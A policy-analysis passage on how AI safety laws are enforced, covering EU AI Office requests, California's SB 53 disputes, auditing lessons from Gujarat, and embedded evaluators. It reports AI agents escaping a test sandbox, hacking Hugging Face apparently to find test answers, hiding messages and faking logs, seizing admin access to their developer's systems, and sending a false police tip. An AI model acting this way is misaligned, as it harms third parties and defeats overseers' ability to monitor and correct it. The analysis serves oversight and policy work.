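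The Code's two exceptions to outside evaluation have conditions. A developer can rely on the evaluation of a similar model only if its own model is at least as safe for the risk in question. A developer that finds nobody qualified must have searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must also treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since repeating an evaluation of a nearly identical model would waste experts' time and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer makes the first judgment about which models are similar and who is qualified. It could also deter evaluators by offering them too little access or time.

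When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. (The more than 180 signatories that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions signed a different code, on labeling AI-generated content.)

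The Act binds all these companies whether or not they signed the Code. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code. Other developers must show in another way that they meet the same duties, and can expect more questions. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not prove it. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

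### The first information requests

The AI Office can now demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office began by requesting information from model providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, 2026. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know when the requests arrived. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, also said that week that the Commission had begun using its powers.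 Other accounts give later dates because they refer to public statements about the requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives August 29, the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported the Commission's confirmation of September 1.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright but asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Mätzler similarly writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission has not said how many companies were in this smaller group.

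Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI system from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company can't answer these questions properly by sending its safety framework. For example, if asked what it did with an evaluator's recommendation, it has to say what it decided or admit that it made no decision.

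The answers are still the companies' own statements, though, and an assessor who relied on Google's answers in 2012 concluded that its privacy program worked. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), researchers, members of the European Parliament and advocacy organizations argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

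The AI Office has some of that capacity. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It can also appoint outside experts. Draft rules would require the Commission to consider shared ownership, staff and contracts when judging whether an expert is independent of the developer (Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). These resources don't guarantee a thorough evaluation, but they give officials a way to check the answers they receive, which New York City's consumer department didn't have.

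The requests about copyright show that enforcement is easiest when a required document is missing. Developers must publish a form summarizing the data they used to train a model, but many had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv. Some of the missing forms may not break the law, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted companies that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. Officials can see from a company's website that a form is missing, but they need to know something about the training data to recognize that a completed form is evasive.

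The first letters were also fairly gentle. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies must reply, but according to Euractiv, the Commission can fine a company only if it ignores both the first request and a second one.

### Questions about escaped models

The Commission has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder. In July 2026, the companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. By July 31, the Commission was in talks with both companies about the incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

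By October 9, the Commission had formally asked both companies for information about the incidents (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Commission found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Uuk reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

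The question about changes in practice is similar to the decision test for a document. If a company replies that a break-in led it to cut off internet access during tests, the Commission can ask for the date of the change and check whether it is still in force. A reply that the company takes security seriously is also informative, because it doesn't name any change.

It is less clear that the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it applies to models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on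 the market. If a court reads these definitions strictly, a developer could have no obligations under the Act for what an unreleased model does, however dangerous the model is.

On that reading, a company could comply fully and sincerely while its riskiest work stayed outside the law, and better documents would not help. The gap may be narrower in practice. A company that later releases the same model in Europe has to assess the model's risks, and it could hardly do so honestly without considering that the model had already broken into another company. The incidents may also reveal weaknesses in the security around models already on the market. But neither argument covers a model that the company only uses internally. SB 53 at least partly addresses such models by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use.

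*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on December 6, 2026, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had obtained answers that the companies had not volunteered, but it had not yet tested in a formal case whether the answers were true or whether the law applied.

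### Fourteen duties at one small company

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied how the people who build AI systems react to the Act's requirements. Jarvers was the AI governance officer at a startup that makes training and support software for industrial workplaces. None of its products counted as high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones did.

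In November 2025, Jarvers held a 90-minute workshop with eight colleagues, seven of them engineers or developers. He presented 14 requirements drawn from the Act. The group discussed what it already did about each one and what more it could do, then ranked the resulting plans by effort and by impact.

Some duties matched what the team wanted anyway. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the developers needed better records to investigate customers' complaints. They installed one logging tool for both purposes. An engineer said the team used to rely on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete, but could now trace what had happened.

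Complying with other duties only meant documenting existing practice. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The team found that its product's names, icons and introductory messages already did this, so it only had to write this down. The paperwork changed nothing for users, but it was accurate, and a regulator could use it to check later versions.

The developers saw a third group of duties as disconnected from their work. They said the Act's technical documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance. They also disliked formal risk management, because they already looked for problems while testing and reviewing code and thought the official process mainly served auditors. On their chart, both duties were in a corner labeled "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact. Data governance was there too, partly because the company used other firms'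 models and could not tell what the rules on training data required of it.

The EU caused part of the uncertainty. The Act promises small companies a simplified documentation form, but the Commission had not yet produced it, so the team did not know whether to write full documentation or wait for the form. This supports the case for delaying duties until the guidance exists.

Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources. That fits the premise that safety staff are in limited supply, though the logging tool shows that the same hours can sometimes go toward both a legal duty and useful work. All 14 duties came from one law, so fragmentation can't explain why some of them felt like box-ticking.

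The developers' ratings measure what they found useful, which may differ from what protects the public. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outsiders need evidence to check a company with its own interests at stake. An engineer who looks for risks informally may do it well, but nobody else can tell, and a problem that no one on the team thinks of will stay hidden. The study is also very small, and the researchers followed the results for only eight weeks. The participants were answering a colleague whose job was to promote compliance, and the company already held two management certifications. The study is good evidence of how one willing team sorted its duties, but weak evidence about a frontier developer under pressure to release a model.

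### What 480 incidents can show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The researchers used software to search the reports and related data for signs that companies had met duties under the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary American framework. They found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale in 77.1% of the incidents, and classified these as noncompliant.

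Almost none of those incidents could have involved a breach of that duty, because it covers only high-risk systems and will not apply to them until December 2027 at the earliest. The incidents from 2020 to 2023 happened before the Act became law.

The method could not establish a breach in any of the cases. A newspaper article about a faulty hiring tool will probably describe the rejected applicants, not the vendor's monitoring software. If the article doesn't mention monitoring, the vendor may have had none, or the reporter may not have asked. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this and say their coding does not replace a legal judgment. For the GDPR, they placed 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents in a separate category for insufficient evidence. Most of the AI Act results arguably belonged in such a category too.

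Their most striking comparison is also partly circular. Of the 24 incidents that companies' own monitoring detected, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders found. But the researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an incident that a company's own monitoring caught was likely to count as compliant. Companies also have little reason to publicize problems they catch and fix early, so the database probably misses many of them.

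The study does document how little the public can learn about a company's safety practices from reports of its failures. Once the monitoring duty applies, authorities will be able to ask a provider for its monitoring records and compare them with the incidents outsiders found.

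## California's first year under SB 53

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Two disputes tested the law in its first year. In one, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its framework. The other was about whether OpenAI had to tell the state that its models had broken into another company's computers.

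### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

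OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex had not needed the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this ability.

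The two readings differ only for models that are dangerously good at hacking but cannot work alone for long. The Midas Project thought such models needed the safeguards, and OpenAI disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Leading a benchmark doesn't prove that a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. Like the German banks that rated their own loans, OpenAI had a financial reason to conclude that the risk was low.

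The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, so no court has decided which reading is correct.

### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

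A law like this penalizes companies for breaking their promises, but not for making vague ones. If OpenAI had promised to add the safeguards to every model with high cyber risk, regardless of the model's autonomy, the case against it would have been easy to prove. If it had promised only to consider them, there would have been no case. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance is also harder to apply when a framework is unclear, because the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

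This dispute shows how unclear wording can help a company defend itself, and lawyers at other developers have probably noticed. It is not evidence that SB 53 makes frameworks vaguer, because OpenAI published the disputed framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. In May 2026, three months after the allegation, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance, which relies on the company's "holistic judgment" of acceptable risk. The timing doesn't establish that the dispute influenced this framework, since OpenAI also wrote it to meet European requirements.

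The fine of $1 million per violation is probably too small to have much influence on how developers draft their frameworks, since it is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity and the expense of an investigation may matter more. Researchers could check whether frameworks have become vaguer by grading the current ones on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025 and comparing developers that SB 53 covers with those it does not.

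Legislators could also make ambiguity in a safety framework count against the company that wrote it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. It also gives no official the power to send an unclear framework back for revision.

### A break-in that OpenAI may not have had to report

The second dispute began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*,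 Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report. Their analysis, for the Institute for Law & AI, found that three of the four require actual harm:

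| Category | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| **Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury** | No, nobody was hurt |
| **Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage** | No, the harm was far smaller |
| **Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury** | No, nobody was hurt |
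| **Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring** | Arguably, if it meets every condition |

The fourth category has three conditions. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena noted that the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

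Later evidence makes deception more likely. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the attack, published a report on it. Mission Local says the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition was arguably met because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

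The last condition, that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with no injuries and limited financial harm far from mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A lawyer could reply that SB 53 specifically lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out. To settle this, officials would need to know how difficult the escape was and how hard it was to stop the models. An incident report is supposed to help them find this out, but under SB 53 someone has to judge the risk before a report is due.

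At a State Assembly committee hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 5 at the latest, 15 days after its own announcement. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings.

If he was right, OpenAI could comply with SB 53's reporting rule without filing a report. It disclosed the attack voluntarily, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The failure was in the rule's scope, unlike checkbox compliance, in which a company files a hollow report to satisfy a legal duty. Legislators can correct the scope only by widening the definition.

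### The same gap in three states

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A developer that reads the definition narrowly in California can therefore do the same in the other two states when reporting duties begin there in 2027. The shared wording saves developers work, but it also means that one narrow reading can keep an event from being reported to any of the three states.

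This is a drawback of the "lock-in effect" CSIS described, in which later bills copied SB 53's weaker provisions. The EU's different wording was more useful here because its Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, though the AI Act may not apply to unreleased models.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 and was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. But that bill counted an event as an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might have been able to make much the same argument. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

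### What the law has produced

The most visible results of SB 53 are the published frameworks, including the compliance documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's restraint for leaving room for experimentation and basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That defense depends on legislators finding out about demonstrated risks, but the state's reporting system apparently did not require anyone to report the one that emerged from OpenAI's models in July.

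The frameworks have at least given outsiders something to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second allegation by the Midas Project in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. This allegation is easier to investigate than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a document has been published.

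The confidential summaries of risks from internal use should be especially relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since at least one of the models involved was unreleased. But SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, according to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI had warned the state that its models might escape a test.

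A developer has to summarize only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that state officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Arnold and Llerena add that the reports have to contain little more than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized, combined information about incidents each year starting in 2027, so the public has no official count until then.

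At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when legislators passed the law, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. An absence of reports could therefore mean full compliance, as could the missing hiring audits in New York City.

OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Some cases may have been trivial, but if hardly any met the legal definition, the state's incident records will omit most of the evidence about a danger that SB 53 explicitly addresses. In the law's findings, the Legislature called timely reporting "essential" for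 informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks".

Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53's protections are tied to the same definition. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents misusing the company's network might not qualify. The employee must also be reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They might hesitate if state officials say a similar event fell below the threshold. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

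### Suing under older laws

California also obtained information about the break-in by investigating it. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Other states also pressed the company, including Pennsylvania, which has no frontier AI law but joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

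Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His complaint alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public by promising strict controls. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

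The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The claim about misleading the public still depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising less. The nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so a vaguer safety framework would be a much weaker defense against it.

Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, but advocacy groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Courts have not yet decided whether these older laws apply to AI models in this way. Lawsuits also can't replace early warning. Bonta filed his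 four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

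In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, who said OpenAI's request might be partly self-interested. Monitoring models during training is expensive, so new rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

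The suspicion is reasonable, but the risk to start-ups depends on which companies the new rules cover. Rules that applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, would put little direct burden on small companies. OpenAI argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb such compliance costs.

The scope of OpenAI's proposal matters at least as much as its motive. The company defined the relevant incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would probably exclude the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. It would probably also exclude an attack in which, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own critical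 systems. The second omission is more serious, because models that can take over their developer's systems might also be able to disable the developer's monitoring.

Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California left the law unchanged.

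### Proposals for 2027

On November 10, the guide by Ziosi and colleagues advised California on implementing SB 53. It treats as open questions how detailed frameworks need to be, which companies the rules should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It says California must ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents and must improve its own ability to evaluate models. One of the guide's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

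The state government went further eight days later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that state agencies had prepared with four outside experts:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment.
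- Companies would report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

These are proposals for legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on them quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

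Baseline standards would address the problem in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the state decided which models needed safeguards against deception, a developer could no longer defend itself by explaining what it had meant to promise. State rules can be ambiguous too, but officials could clarify them for every company at once. But applying the standards to all AI companies would strengthen the concern about start-ups, unless legislators exempted smaller companies from the most expensive duties.

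The shutdown proposal revives part of SB 1047, but it might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. According to Bonta's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company can't shut down agents it doesn't know have escaped, so a shutdown power would also require much better monitoring.

Wider incident reporting would fix the gap in SB 53 more directly, but it could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services. One company alone says it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and large fines could lead developers to report defensively, as banks do. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring rapid reports only for the most severe incidents and letting companies describe many other incidents in periodic reports. They would also let companies combine and anonymize reports, so that companies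 that look hard for problems aren't worse off for finding them.

If California widens its definition and New York and Illinois do not, regulation will become more fragmented, and developers will have to check some incidents against two American definitions instead of one. In return, at least one state will hear about an event like the Hugging Face attack without relying on the company's goodwill.

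## Independent checks on safety claims

In November 2026, California's state agencies recommended that independent organizations test AI models at every stage from training to deployment. The value of these checks depends on what the checkers examine, because confirming that a developer has published a safety framework reveals almost nothing about its models.

### Three levels of checking

Outsiders can check a safety claim at three levels. An existence check establishes that a required document exists. A compliance check establishes that the company does what the document says. An effectiveness check establishes that doing so reduces the risk.

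| Check | What the checker needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | The company's website or a regulator's files | A missing or late document |
| **Compliance** | Internal records and interviews with staff | A policy-practice gap |
| **Effectiveness** | The model, and separate evidence of how dangerous it is | A means-ends gap |

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to test, before every release, whether the model can help people work with dangerous pathogens. Anyone can read the framework and confirm the promise. To check compliance, an auditor would compare the release dates with the test logs and ask who saw the results. To check effectiveness, researchers might give novices laboratory tasks with and without help from different models, then see whether the models that scored low on the developer's test helped less. If they helped just as much,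 the test would not be a useful measure of the risk, even if the developer ran it before every release.

The Midas Project checked whether OpenAI had published certain risk assessments, and complained that it had not. In an earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the group tried to check from outside whether OpenAI had kept a promise, but the promise was ambiguous and only OpenAI could fully judge the test results.

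### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes outside auditors honest comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to send its pollution board a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year and sample the plant's wastewater and smoke. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment the researchers ran with the board.

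The old system had strict safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped measurements. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly used them.

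Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central fund |
| **Fee** | Whatever the plant and auditor agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| **Rechecks** | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
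| **Pay for accuracy** | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, and 40,000 or 35,000 for the rest |

Rechecking just one reading in five can strongly deter repeated falsification. If the colleges pick readings independently and an auditor falsifies ten, the chance that a college will remeasure at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

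The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

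About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at other plants, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They argued that the parts depended on one another. For example, rechecks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win their next client. Participation did not differ significantly between the new and old systems. In each year, about 30% of the plants in the new system submitted no audit.

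Two evaluators judging whether an AI model is deceptive can't be expected to get similar results, as two chemists sampling the same discharge outlet can. But a second evaluator could still borrow part of the chemists' method by rerunning a random selection of a developer's tests and comparing the scores, without repeating the whole assessment.

### Audit rules in Illinois, California and New York

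Large developers in Illinois must undergo an annual audit from 2028. Because the duty falls on the developer, it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The auditor will need to see test logs and records of release decisions, as well as the published framework, to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The audit's most important reader will be the Attorney General, who alone can sue. CSIS notes that the Illinois law, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also imposes duties on the auditors.

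California has begun to organize AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to use them. The governor describes two recently signed laws that he has ordered agencies to fast-track. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for safety and risk, and these assessments could include effectiveness checks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

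A registry can exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still pick the most lenient auditor on the list. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and that did not make their reports reliable. SB 53 still makes outside evaluation optional, so a frontier developer decides whether to hire an evaluator, which one, and what to show it. The public gets the developer's account of the evaluator's role. If California makes independent testing mandatory, legislators will have to decide who assigns and pays the testers.

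California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements before the governors signed them. CSIS reports that New York's requirement met fierce opposition and that California legislators had added theirs only in July 2025. It says industry opposition makes such provisions fragile, and suspects that Michigan's pending bill, which still requires outside evaluation, could lose its requirement too. Companies also objected to outside evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice, saying it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

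### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have since given outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic also supplied computers and office space.

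METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can redact confidential details but cannot veto a report. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. The company made these arrangements because it thinks some safety evidence would help criminals or competitors if published, so an evaluator should read it on the public's behalf.

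OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators can see far more than the Midas Project could, and the public can read at least part of what they find. But the developers chose the evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot dismiss its supervisors.

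### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument is a chain of eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. One section is a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

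Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would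 think.

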